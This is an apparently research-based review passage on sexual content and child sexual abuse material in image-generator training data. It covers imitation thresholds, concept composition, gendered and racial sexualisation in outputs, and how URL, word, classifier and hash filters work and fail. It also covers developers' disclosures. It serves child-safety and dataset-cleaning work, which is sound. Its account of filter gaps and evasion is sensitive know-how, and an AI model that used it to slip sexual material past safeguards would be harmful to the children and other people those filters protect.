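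These thresholds show that a model can learn to imitate something from a small share of its training data. The earlier models learned from a dataset of 2.3 billion images, so 364 pictures is about one in six million. The links to suspected CSAM that LAION later removed were a larger share of its dataset, about one in 2.6 million. That does not show that the models had seen enough illegal images to learn from, because such images vary widely in what they show, whereas a face looks much the same in every picture. Imitation of a particular victim depends on the number of pictures of that person, and the LAION audits counted links but not how many showed the same victim.

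Even an effective filter can leave enough legal adult content in the training data to exceed thresholds of this size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crawl contains ten million pornographic pictures and a filter misses one in a thousand. That leaves 10,000, far above any threshold in the table. All of this applies to pretraining, whereas fine-tuning can teach a model a new person or style from far fewer pictures.

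### Combining concepts learned separately

Concept composition makes image generators useful. A user can ask for a chair shaped like an avocado and get one, even if the training data contained no such chair. The model has learned what each word contributes to a picture and can apply both at once.

Removing CSAM from a dataset may not be enough to stop a model from producing it. Creţu and colleagues point out that a model that has learned about children from ordinary pictures and about sex from legal pornography may be able to combine the two without having seen any illegal image. To prevent this by filtering the data, a developer has to remove either the pictures of children or the pornography, which means removing a great deal of lawful material.

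Whether a model can combine two concepts depends on how it learned them. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this in a small, controlled setting in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. Their pictures showed a circle or a triangle, red or blue, large or small, which gives eight combinations. They trained a small diffusion model on only four of them: a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle and a small red circle. They then asked it to generate combinations that were not in its training data.

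The model first learned the four combinations in its data. It then managed unseen pictures that differed from a training example in one property, and later, quite suddenly, the small blue triangle, which differs in two. Okawa and colleagues explain the jump with a simple formula. If a model has a probability $p$ of learning a given property at each training step, and a picture needs $n$ separate properties, then the probability that it can make the picture after $t$ steps is

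$$P(n) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n.$$

A picture is wrong if any one of its properties is wrong, so the model's chances of having learned each property multiply. If it has a 50% chance of having learned each of three properties, its chance of having learned all three is only 12.5%. At 90% each the chance is 73%, and at 99% it is 97%. The ability to combine properties can therefore seem absent for much of training and then appear quickly, so a test early in training could be falsely reassuring.

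The experiment also varied how many examples of one combination the data contained. The model learned to change colour from about ten examples, but learned to change shape only after the number of examples passed a distinct minimum. Okawa and colleagues took this as encouraging for data filtering because, although no filter removes everything, a model may never learn a concept if the number of examples left is below the minimum.

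A model can also fail to combine concepts correctly. When the researchers chose training pictures in which small size and triangular shape were harder to separate, the model drew small triangles instead of small circles, and fine-tuning did not fix the error. Similarly, Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in unusual colours, but when asked for a panda in a new colour, it tended to change the background or lighting instead.

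Okawa and colleagues reasonably warn against applying their numbers directly to large models, since eight kinds of coloured shape are much simpler than the content of the web. But they found part of the same pattern in photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) adds newer support from models of ordinary size. It recovered reusable concepts from already trained diffusion models and used them to generate combinations missing from the data. It suggests that large models have learned so many basic concepts that much of what appears to be outside their training data is a new combination of those concepts.

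Composition is therefore a serious route for large image generators, though it may not work for every pair of concepts. Creţu and colleagues tested it using a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for illegal material, and found that filtering out most pictures of children gave only limited protection. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, lists selectively blocking such combinations as an unsolved problem.

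### Sexualised images that nobody asked for

An image generator learns to imitate the pictures that accompany a given caption. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty pictures captioned with a certain word is sexual. A model that imitates the data faithfully will then produce a sexual picture about one time in twenty when a user types that word, whatever the user intended. The 2021 audit of LAION-400M found that ordinary words connected with women often returned pornography, so one would expect models trained on that dataset to be biased against women.

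The skew is already measurable in CLIP, the model that LAION used to match pictures with captions and that early versions of Stable Diffusion used to read prompts. *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested nine CLIP models on non-sexual photographs of male and female scientists, doctors and chief executives, twenty of each. It measured whether the models placed each picture closer to descriptions of sex or of the profession. The pictures of women were significantly closer to the sexual descriptions in eight of the nine models for chief executives, seven for doctors and three for scientists. The largest gap was 1.2 standard deviations, and psychologists consider 0.8 large.

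Wolfe and colleagues gave two image generators neutral prompts that stated only a person's age and whether they were a girl or a boy. An automatic detector flagged up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's images of girls as sexualised, and up to 73% of those from VQGAN-CLIP, an older generator. The rate for boys never exceeded 9%. These figures are the highest for any single age, not averages, but the gap between girls and boys is still very wide. Some of the prompts described minors, so the problem goes well beyond stereotyping.

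Nationality, as well as gender, affects how sexualized a model's images of people are. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for front-facing photographs of people, using 136 prompts that varied only the gender and the country or continent. They generated 50 images per prompt and ran them through a detector that scores pictures from 0 to 1 in several categories, including "sexy".

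| Person in the prompt | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|
| Man | 0.04 |
| Person of nonbinary gender | 0.10 |
| Woman | 0.26 |
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 |
| Woman from Peru | 0.63 |
| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 |
| Woman from Egypt | 0.28 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 |
| Woman from Ethiopia | 0.14 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 |

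The scores for Latin American women would have been higher still if Stable Diffusion's own safety filter had not blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru. The findings are clearest for Latin America and fit the title's broader claim about women of colour less well. Women from Ethiopia and Japan scored slightly lower than women from the UK, and women from Egypt scored lower than women from the USA.

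The exact values are also somewhat uncertain. For several countries, the average "sexy" and "neutral" scores add up to more than 1, which should not happen if they are probabilities of separate categories. The paper also gives the score for British women as 0.11 in one place and 0.16 in another. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between 0.77 and 0.16. Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that the detector may be biased, though earlier work found that its errors were mostly failures to flag sexual images that human raters caught.

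Newer image generators still produce sexualised images from prompts that don't ask for them. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, a model whose developers say they trained it only on 80 million "safe for work" images. The prompts asked for a full-length photograph of a man, a woman or a non-binary person with some feature of appearance, such as blue eyes or a big nose. Sixty women and non-binary people aged 20 to 35 rated 1,200 of the images, three raters per image, on a six-point scale from "safe" to sexualised or nude. About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale.

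The raters saw no significant difference between the two generators, so F-Lite's "safe" training data gave it no visible advantage. The labels may have been poor, and nobody outside the company can check them. The 22% figure is not comparable with those from the earlier studies, because a full-length picture shows more of the body than a portrait and a prompt about a person's looks is not quite neutral.

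Dinkar and colleagues also report that plainly worded prompts for women received the lowest ratings for sexualisation, the opposite of what the earlier studies suggest. This may be a sign error, because the statistical package they used normally subtracts the first group in each pair from the second. If it did so here, their table shows higher ratings for those prompts.

Sexualisation can also enter after pretraining. Developers often use a reward model, which scores how much people are likely to prefer a picture, to train a generator further or to choose between several results. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what such scores favour. Their prompts named a person's race and gender and an everyday activity, such as holding a phone. They kept the generator $M$ and the prompt $p$ fixed, and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise $z$ to raise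 the reward model's score $R$:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z R\big(M(p,z),\,p\big).$$

When the noise was adjusted to raise the score from PickScore, a popular reward model, the share of pictures that a detector flagged as explicit rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. In some pictures of women, the clothes gradually disappeared as the score rose. Raising a score that measured only quality should have made the pictures sharper or closer to the prompt, so these results show that a higher "quality" score can partly reflect bare skin. They do not predict how often a current product will sexualise someone, because this method is more aggressive than what most products do and the three generators were not new.

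PickScore learned from a web app where anonymous users typed prompts and picked their favourite among the generated images. Its measure of quality therefore partly reflects the tastes of those users, or of the most active ones. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that an earlier study had found CSAM in the app's dataset. Because the dataset's pictures came from image generators, no filter on the original web crawl could have prevented this contamination.

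Researchers have studied text less than images, although Wolfe and colleagues cite earlier findings that the language models GPT-2 and Google's PaLM sexualised women in their writing. The image experiments all used open models. Wolfe and colleagues left out OpenAI's DALL-E because its bias corrections, whose design was unknown, would have made a controlled test impossible. Current commercial generators add filters and change prompts without showing the user, so their rates could be much lower than those above.

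### Why a very low rate still matters

Even a harmless-looking prompt can sometimes produce an unsafe image because the starting noise is random, as Liu, Zhang and Long note in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2026). They also show that unsafe content can be determined early in the generation process. In one example, they gave Stable Diffusion a violent prompt for only the first denoising step, then switched to a prompt about a dog on grass, and the finished image still contained blood.

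Consider an image service with invented numbers: one unwanted nude image in every 10,000 requests, and a million requests a day. The service then produces

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100$$

unwanted nude images a day. A user who makes 1,000 pictures a year has about a 10% chance of getting at least one. If all 100 images came from the 1% of requests that mention women from certain countries, the rate for those requests would be one in 100.

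Rates this low are hard to measure. A tester who generates $n$ images and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean images. Ghosh and Caliskan's study used 50 images per prompt. Even if all 50 were clean, the true rate for that prompt could still be nearly 6%. Tests of this size can reveal a strong bias but can't show that a product is safe for millions of users.

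### The unknown effect of a few illegal images

Nobody has shown how much the abuse images in LAION-5B changed Stable Diffusion or any other model. A model's ability to produce illegal material does not prove that it learned from such material, because composition could give the same result. To measure the effect, researchers would have to train two models on data that differed only in those images and compare their outputs. Possessing the images is illegal in most countries, and Kale and colleagues point out that deliberately generating such material is illegal too, even for a test. They list as an open question whether incomplete removal can stop a model from learning to produce CSAM, and recommend experiments with harmless substitutes.

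The evidence does not show whether the illegal images taught these models to produce abuse imagery. The models may have been able to do so anyway, since LAION-5B also linked to large amounts of legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children. But the illegal images could still have mattered, even at one in millions. Verma and colleagues found that a similar share was enough for a model to learn a face, and memorisation depends on how often a picture recurs rather than on the size of its category. Composition is probably the larger factor because there was so much more legal material to learn from, but no experiment has separated its effect from that of the illegal images.

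## How sexual material is detected and filtered out of datasets

A dataset filter has to sort billions of items in a fraction of a second each, usually using one kind of evidence: the web address, the words, the pixels or a fingerprint of the file. Builders tend to run the checks that need the least computation first, so that the more demanding ones have fewer items to process. Each kind of check misses material that another would catch, so most pipelines use several.

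### Web addresses

The filter that needs the least computation checks only a page's address against a blocklist of pornographic sites. Several text datasets use the same blocklist, which a French university publishes and schools use to control internet access. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes the multilingual dataset OSCAR, explains that people and programs add entries and that the list changes two or three times a week. The blocklist's adult section held about 3.7 million records at the time, including some social networks whose users post adult material.

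Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, used a later version of the blocklist to build a five-trillion-token English dataset. This version banned 4.6 million domains, about 99% of them in the adult category. In a first test on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). The number of matching pages per site ranged from one to 79,000, so they inspected every site with more than 4,000 by hand. They found fewer than 100 sites listed by mistake, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites, but these were so large that they accounted for a significant part of what the list removed. Checking the biggest sites fixed much of the error with little work, but small harmless sites on the list stayed banned because nobody checked them.

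Penedo and colleagues also scored the words in each page's address to catch sites that were not on the list. They banned a page if its address contained one of the most explicit words, even inside a longer string, because some sites break up such words to evade filters. Less explicit words counted only if they stood alone, and ambiguous ones only if at least two appeared. The requirement for two ambiguous words protects medical and legal pages.

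A blocklist's coverage also depends on the languages its contributors know. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) used the same French list but had to extend it because it included only some Japanese sites. The researchers added any site where more than a tiny share of pages contained banned expressions, and accepted that this would also block many harmless sites.

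RefinedWeb filtered adult content by web address alone, because classifiers that read text tend to remove too much writing by minorities and word blocklists tend to remove legal and medical pages. The method still depends partly on a classifier's judgements, since its builders chose the words for the address filter partly by looking at pages that a toxicity classifier had scored as outliers. The filter also misses explicit material at ordinary addresses, such as an erotic story on a general fiction site.

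### Words on the page

A word blocklist is a very crude way to filter documents by their text. The best-known example is the one used for C4, a dataset that Google researchers made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the filter removed every document that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

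One word is enough, however long the document, so the rule is much harsher on long texts. Suppose that a harmless text has a 1% chance of containing a listed word in any given thousand words. A short news item of 500 words then has about a 0.5% chance of removal. For a novel of 80,000 words the chance is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{80} \approx 55\%.$$

One fix is to measure the share of a page's words that are on the list instead. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) reports that ROOTS, a multilingual dataset, used such a "flagged word ratio". If $k$ of a page's $T$ words are on the list, the filter drops the page when $k/T$ exceeds a set limit. This keeps the novel with one rude word but removes a page of pornographic video titles with twenty. However, a long document with one very explicit chapter may pass because the other chapters lower the ratio.

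Both rules have the same weaknesses as the word list that Luccioni and Viviano used in their audit. But anyone can read the list and predict what the filter will do, which is not true of a classifier.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of words tend to be explicit, and its builder has to choose the score above which to delete text. Dolma reports that its sentence-level "hate" and "NSFW" filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the content at a threshold of 0.4, and between 29.1% and 34.9% at 0.0004. Lowering the threshold a thousandfold removed only about five times as much because most sentences score close to 0 or 1.

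Soldaini and colleagues trained small language models on both versions, and the stricter filter generally produced the better model. They chose the looser filter because they needed two to three trillion tokens, and their filters for quality, harmful content and duplicates removed mostly different text, so each one shrank the dataset further. The amount of sexual text in Dolma therefore depends partly on how large they wanted the dataset to be. They planned to start later versions from a larger crawl and filter more strictly.

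For Reddit posts, they could also use labels from users. They dropped posts that users had marked "over 18" when posting, along with everything from 26,123 forums that were banned or not safe for work (NSFW). Those forums included any where more than 10% of posts had an NSFW tag. Human labels capture context that a word score can't, but a support forum whose members tag cautiously could easily cross the 10% threshold.

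*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent pipeline, built for a Swiss open model with training text in 1,811 languages. The team trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and deleted the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. Deleting a fixed share avoids relying on a fixed score, which may mean different things in Polish and in Chinese. But it assumes that every language has the same share of toxic pages. If 10% of the pages in one language are toxic, at least half of them stay in, and if only 1% are, at least four-fifths of the deleted pages are harmless.

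The Apertus toxicity filter is also a weaker barrier to pornography than its name suggests. Its training labels cover violence, abuse, and bias related to race, gender and sexuality, religion or ability. Only the Chinese classifier also learned from comments labeled for sexual toxicity. An explicit story about two affectionate adults might well get a low toxicity score.

Most of the 1,811 languages had no toxicity filter, but those languages supply little of the text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also exempted code, mathematics and two English collections of educational pages because they considered such material already strictly selected. That is reasonable for code, but as a result, nearly 60% of the text available in the first stage of training had not gone through the toxicity filter.

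### Image classifiers and models that answer questions

An image classifier scores either an image's pixels or a numerical summary of them. LAION's explicitness score came from a small classifier that read the summaries CLIP had already produced, so scoring billions of pictures took very little extra computation. But the classifier can use only the information the summary retains, and the Stanford audit found that it was not very accurate.

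OpenAI described a more careful procedure in 2022 for DALL-E 2, an image generator it has since replaced. Its staff defined each category they wanted to remove, including sexual content, and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. They trained a classifier on these and improved it in rounds. To reduce false alarms, they had people label pictures the classifier had flagged. To find what it was missing, they identified explicit pictures it tended to get wrong, searched the unlabelled data for similar ones and had people label those too. OpenAI then set the threshold to catch as much as possible, even though this also removed harmless pictures, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to remove what it has already learned.

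Such a classifier learns one definition. If the developer later decides to keep breastfeeding photos, people have to label new examples and train it again. A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. The developer can ask whether a picture is pornography, a medical photograph or a work of art, and can change the rule by rewriting the question. The model can use the surroundings in the picture, like a hospital bed or a gallery wall, but it can't be used to determine facts that the picture doesn't show, such as whether the person consented.

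The main obstacle is computing time. If each answer takes a tenth of a second on one processor, two billion pictures take more than six years of processor time. A developer can spread the work over many machines, but a small classifier would need only a fraction of that processor time. A more flexible model may also be less accurate. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a text model that judges content against a written policy, and reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still do better. The same is probably true of images, at least for categories as common as nudity.

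### What moving the threshold does

Two numbers describe how well a filter works at a given threshold. Recall, $r$, is the share of unwanted items it catches, and the false positive rate, $f$, is the share of harmless items it flags. If a share $\pi$ of $N$ images is explicit, the filter removes $\pi r N$ explicit images, misses $\pi(1-r)N$ and discards $(1-\pi)fN$ harmless ones.

Suppose 3% of a hypothetical dataset of 2 billion images, or 60 million, are explicit. A filter with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would remove 57 million of them and miss 3 million. It would also discard 38.8 million of the 1.94 billion harmless images. The other two rows show how the same classifier might perform at a higher and a lower threshold, again with invented rates.

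| Filter setting | Recall | False positive rate | Explicit images removed | Explicit images missed | Harmless images discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.2% | 48 million | 12 million | 3.9 million |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 57 million | 3 million | 38.8 million |
| Strict | 99% | 10% | 59.4 million | 0.6 million | 194 million |

Stricter settings discard many more harmless images for each additional explicit image they catch. Going from the lenient to the middle setting removes 9 million more explicit images, along with about four harmless images for each. Going on to the strict setting removes only 2.4 million more, along with about 65 harmless images for each. Whether the stricter filtering is worthwhile depends on how many explicit images a model needs to learn from. Even the strict setting leaves 600,000, far above the imitation thresholds that Verma and colleagues measured.

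The share of removed images that really are explicit, called precision, is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Precision is about 60% at the middle setting. It depends on $\pi$ as well as on the filter, so the same filter is less precise on a cleaner dataset.

A developer can discard fewer harmless images by running a second, slower check on the flagged ones. The middle setting flags 95.8 million images, which a vision-language model would take about 111 days to check on one processor at a tenth of a second each. If the second check had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would restore 38 million of the harmless images, along with 2.85 million explicit ones. In practice, different models often misclassify the same images, so the gain would be smaller.

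### Finding known abuse images

To detect CSAM, developers mostly use hash matching, which compares file fingerprints (hashes). Thiel and LAION also used this method. Organisations can share fingerprints where they could not lawfully share the images, and developers can check a dataset without anyone having to look at the images.

LAION used exact fingerprints, which find only identical copies. A perceptual fingerprint records the coarse pattern of a picture in a short string of bits, which changes only slightly when somebody resizes or compresses the file. Software declares a match if the fingerprints of two pictures, $h(x)$ and $h(y)$, differ in no more than $k$ bits:

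$$d\big(h(x),h(y)\big) \leq k.$$

A larger $k$ catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Amazon's million false reports came from deliberately loose matching. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends Meta's PDQ for matching images, YouTube's CSAI Match for videos, and lists of known material from NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation.

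Both kinds of fingerprint find only known files, because an image gets onto a list only after somebody has found it and a trained analyst has confirmed what it shows. Each fingerprint describes one picture, so a new photograph of the same child will not match. AI-generated CSAM makes this worse, since a model can produce any number of new pictures. NCMEC offers a list of AI-generated material, but it too can contain only files that someone has already found.

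Similarity search, which gave Thiel hundreds of thousands of new candidates in LAION-5B, reaches a little further. It compares numerical summaries like CLIP's, and the usual measure of closeness between two summaries $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

The search returns the nearest neighbours of confirmed items, so it misses material that doesn't resemble any of them. The neighbours of an abuse image may also include legal pornography and family photos, so someone still has to check the candidates by other means.

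### Classifiers for abuse images that nobody has catalogued

Detecting new abuse images requires a classifier trained to recognize them, but almost no one can build one in the usual way. Companies cannot lawfully collect the training examples, their engineers cannot review the classifier's mistakes, and outside researchers cannot share a test set to compare products. The people who may lawfully label the material risk lasting psychological harm from seeing so much of it.

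Some developers build CSAM detectors without training on illegal material by combining a nudity classifier with an age estimator, both of which can learn from lawful pictures. This works badly for teenagers who look like young adults, and it misses exploitative pictures without nudity. Other developers work with an organisation that is legally allowed to hold the material. Thorn and Google both offer classifiers for previously unseen CSAM, but until recently the makers of such tools published little about how well they worked. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) write that platforms had relied on "fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers".

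OpenAI released its own classifier on November 16, 2026, free to organisations it approves. NCMEC let the company train and test it on data from past cases under controlled access. The classifier also separately signals whether an image may be AI-generated. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that applicants must be able to review flagged content and report it to NCMEC, which is also a condition for other free tools of this kind. The Amazon affair shows why this requirement is needed, but a small university group that wants to clean a dataset may have no one who can do such reviews.

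*OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested the new classifier on users' uploads and estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. OpenAI added that flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first figure, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags makes precision $1/0.52 \approx 1.9$ times as high. Partner companies measured different things. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the tool caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

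These results don't carry over to a web crawl, where abuse images are much rarer. Confirmed CSAM made up at most about two in a million of the items Amazon scanned. At that rate, a classifier that catches 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags only one harmless image in 10,000 would flag about 1.8 abusive images and 100 harmless ones per million, so fewer than one flag in 50 would be correct.

OpenAI's (2026) documentation for the tool also breaks down its performance by age, sex and race. Rodriguez and colleagues point to the most troubling result, which is that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. If the test data resemble real cases, a dataset cleaned with this tool would retain a disproportionate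 number of images of Black victims.

Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless rightly praise OpenAI for publishing the figures. Other developers of such classifiers publish no comparable documentation, so outsiders can't tell whether their tools perform better or worse. The gaps may come partly from the case data, which OpenAI did not collect. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's database, may have different gaps.

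### What developers report about their own data

Most leading companies now say how they clean their training data, but rarely in much detail. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a Thorn report on the year to April 2025, gives the fullest comparison. Six developers described how they keep abuse images out of their data, though Thorn did not audit their answers.

| Developer | What it reported |
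|---|---|
| Anthropic | Was setting up matching against standard lists of known CSAM, and had begun to run a general adult-content filter over crawled images |
| Google | Uses hash matching and child-safety classifiers at several stages; found CSAM in training datasets in 2025 and reported it |
| Meta | Filters datasets for CSAM, except those that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with standard protections |
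| Metaphysic | Uses only film studios' footage, with consent, and has people review every item |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity from images with its own classifiers, and excludes certain domains |
| OpenAI | Takes steps to remove CSAM and other harmful content |

Meta's exception for well-protected platforms looks risky because an exempted platform could still host CSAM. Meta judges platforms partly by whether they prohibit CSAM and publicly say they screen for it, but the Stanford audit traced suspected abuse images in LAION-5B to mainstream social networks, many of which do screen. Google takes a similar approach for part of its data, drawing on sources with built-in protections, such as its search index, but it also runs its own filters.

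Mistral says it has checked 100% of its datasets for abuse material, but according to a footnote in the report, this refers to its general adult-content filter. This approach is simple, and staff don't have to work out what a nude picture shows. However, such filters can miss abuse images, which may be poorly lit home recordings or show no nudity. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) therefore recommends adding specialised tools and expert review.

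Only Metaphysic, which makes visual effects for films, reported an accuracy figure, of around 95% for its sexual-content detector, with lower performance for age estimation. Accuracy alone is not very informative, because in the example with 3% explicit images, a filter that removed nothing would be 97% accurate. Mistral declined to publish any figures for its classifiers.

None of the six answers mentions lawful erotic writing, so they don't show how much of it the companies' language models learn from. Companies tend to be more specific about how they screen user uploads than about how they filter training data. Runway, which develops video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it scans all user-provided content with both hash databases and a classifier for unknown CSAM. OpenAI also names the tools it uses on uploads, but its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025)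 covers training data in a sentence about avoiding and filtering child abuse and exploitation material.

### Keeping children and adult content apart

All these methods check one item at a time, but a model can combine lawful pictures of children with lawful pornography. *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*, by Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that works on technology and society, therefore advises developers not to include images, videos or audio recordings of children in any dataset that contains adult sexual content. The advice applies to both open and closed models, and to organisations that host datasets. The paper also advises developers of models that make people look younger to leave out adult sexual content altogether.

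A general-purpose image generator must be able to draw families and classrooms, so its developer will usually comply with the recommendation by removing adult content. A company that makes a generator for adults could remove images of children instead. Either way, compliance depends on the accuracy of the classifiers. At the middle setting in the example, 3 million explicit images would remain alongside all the pictures of children. Removing the pictures of children is probably harder, because age estimation is weak. The recommendation is that developers "make best efforts", which allows for imperfect filtering.

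The public pledge is weaker than the recommendation. Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI signed it in April 2024, and Invoke joined that July, according to Thorn (2024). They promised to detect and remove abuse material from their training data. But they promised only to "address the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in video, image and audio datasets, which a company could claim to do with an output filter. Meta (2024) added that it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

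Some signatories also accepted a list of detailed measures. Stability AI, for example, commits in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* to separating depictions of children from adult sexual content in the training data for its video, image and audio models. Metaphysic reports that it uses its detectors to keep the two kinds of material apart. Civitai and Invoke host or run other companies' models and said they had no training data to clean, so this part of the pledge has little effect on them.

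The pledge on mixing does not cover text, although a language model can combine what it has learned about children and about sex just as an image generator can. Thorn concluded in its review of the first year that more companies need measures against such combinations, for every kind of data. Strictly separating the two subjects would be much harder in text than in images, because children appear in so many kinds of ordinary writing, including novels that also contain sex scenes between adults.

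## Whether filtering the data keeps sexual content out of outputs

The case for filtering training data rests on four claims:

1. A model can produce only what its data taught it.
2. Filters can find nearly all of the unwanted material.
3. What the filters miss is too little for a model to learn from.
4. Nobody puts the material back later.

If all four are true, a filtered model can't produce the unwanted content, whatever a user types. Otherwise, filtering may help but doesn't guarantee this. Developers still filter, usually as one safeguard among several. For instance, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing NSFW content from a model's pretraining data and then giving the model separate safety training.

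### Whether a model is limited to what it has seen

In 2021 OpenAI wanted to release a small version of its image generator GLIDE without giving strangers a tool for faking pictures of people. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) describe in *GLIDE* how they removed pictures of people from the training data. They labelled several thousand random pictures by hand, trained a classifier on them, and set its threshold so that it missed fewer than 1% of the pictures with people. They used it to filter several hundred million images and trained a model on those that remained. Testers tried to make the model generate people but never got a recognisable human.

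Creţu and colleagues got a similar result when they asked an older version of Stable Diffusion for a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, and so could not have been in its training data. Neither the character's name nor 20 written descriptions of it produced a correct picture.

Both tests looked for a single concept that was entirely missing from the training data. AI-generated CSAM combines two concepts, children and sexual content, and a model that has learned each separately may be able to combine them without having seen an example. GLIDE avoided this problem by removing all images of people from its training data, but few customers want an image generator that can't draw people.

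An unfiltered model can also expand what a filtered one produces. When Nichol and colleagues used a public copy of CLIP to guide the filtered GLIDE, the two models together produced some recognisable facial expressions. The same CLIP did about as well with a different public generator, so the knowledge of faces probably came from CLIP, which was trained on unfiltered data.

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how training data affects outputs. The researchers trained the same image generator several times, varying the share of unsafe pictures in the training data. An automatic classifier labeled pictures unsafe if they fell into any of nine categories, including nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons and disasters. Each model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to provoke unsafe results.

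| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of outputs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Even the model trained on no flagged pictures gave an unsafe result about one time in six. To test whether the classifier had missed some unsafe pictures, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on pictures that four different classifiers all labelled safe, and its rate was still 13.6%. They conclude that the generator was probably combining safe parts into unsafe scenes. Some of the unsafe results also came from the ready-made text encoder, since the rate fell from 16.6% to 9.6% when they replaced it with one designed to be safer.

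These totals are a poor guide to sexual content alone, because a model can assemble a disaster scene from harmless pictures much more easily than a naked body. Of all the categories, nudity and sexual content responded most consistently to the training data. In the dataset with 1.2% unsafe pictures, nudity made up 28% of those pictures but caused about 44% of the increase in unsafe outputs, while weapons made up 37.5% and caused about 20%. The claim that a model can produce only what it has seen is therefore closer to the truth for nudity than for most other unwanted content.

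### How much the filters find

Creţu and colleagues studied filtering as a defence against AI-generated CSAM. They removed only the pictures of children, which is one way to follow Thorn's advice to keep children and adult content apart. They compared more than 20 automatic methods of finding these pictures. The most thorough method gave a vision-language model each picture with its caption, and also flagged any picture whose caption contained a word from a long list of terms for children. On a hand-labelled test set, it caught 93.9% of the pictures of children but wrongly flagged 35% of the others, so only about a third of the flagged pictures showed a child.

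The researchers applied this detector to two datasets. CC3M has carefully cleaned captions, while LAION-Face is a larger and messier collection of pictures with human faces. A better detector for LAION-Face existed, but running it would have taken an estimated 11,920 days and cost $23,400.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Pictures of children caught | 93.9% | 87.3% |
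| Share of all pictures removed | 27.2% | 26.7% |
| Pictures of children left (estimate) | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Their share of the filtered dataset | 0.6% | 2.1% |

Only about 7% of the pictures in CC3M showed a child, so most of what the filter removed was harmless and irrelevant. GLIDE's filter missed far less, probably because it is easier to recognise a person than to tell a person's age. Even the people who labelled the CC3M test set by hand disagreed on 63 of its 10,000 pictures.

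A filter that removes nearly all pictures of people can still leave many in a large dataset. Nichol and colleagues checked their filter on a fresh batch of 1,024 pictures and found no people it had missed. But a check of that size can't rule out that 0.3% of the remaining pictures show people, which could mean hundreds of thousands of pictures in a dataset as large as theirs.

### What filtered models still produce

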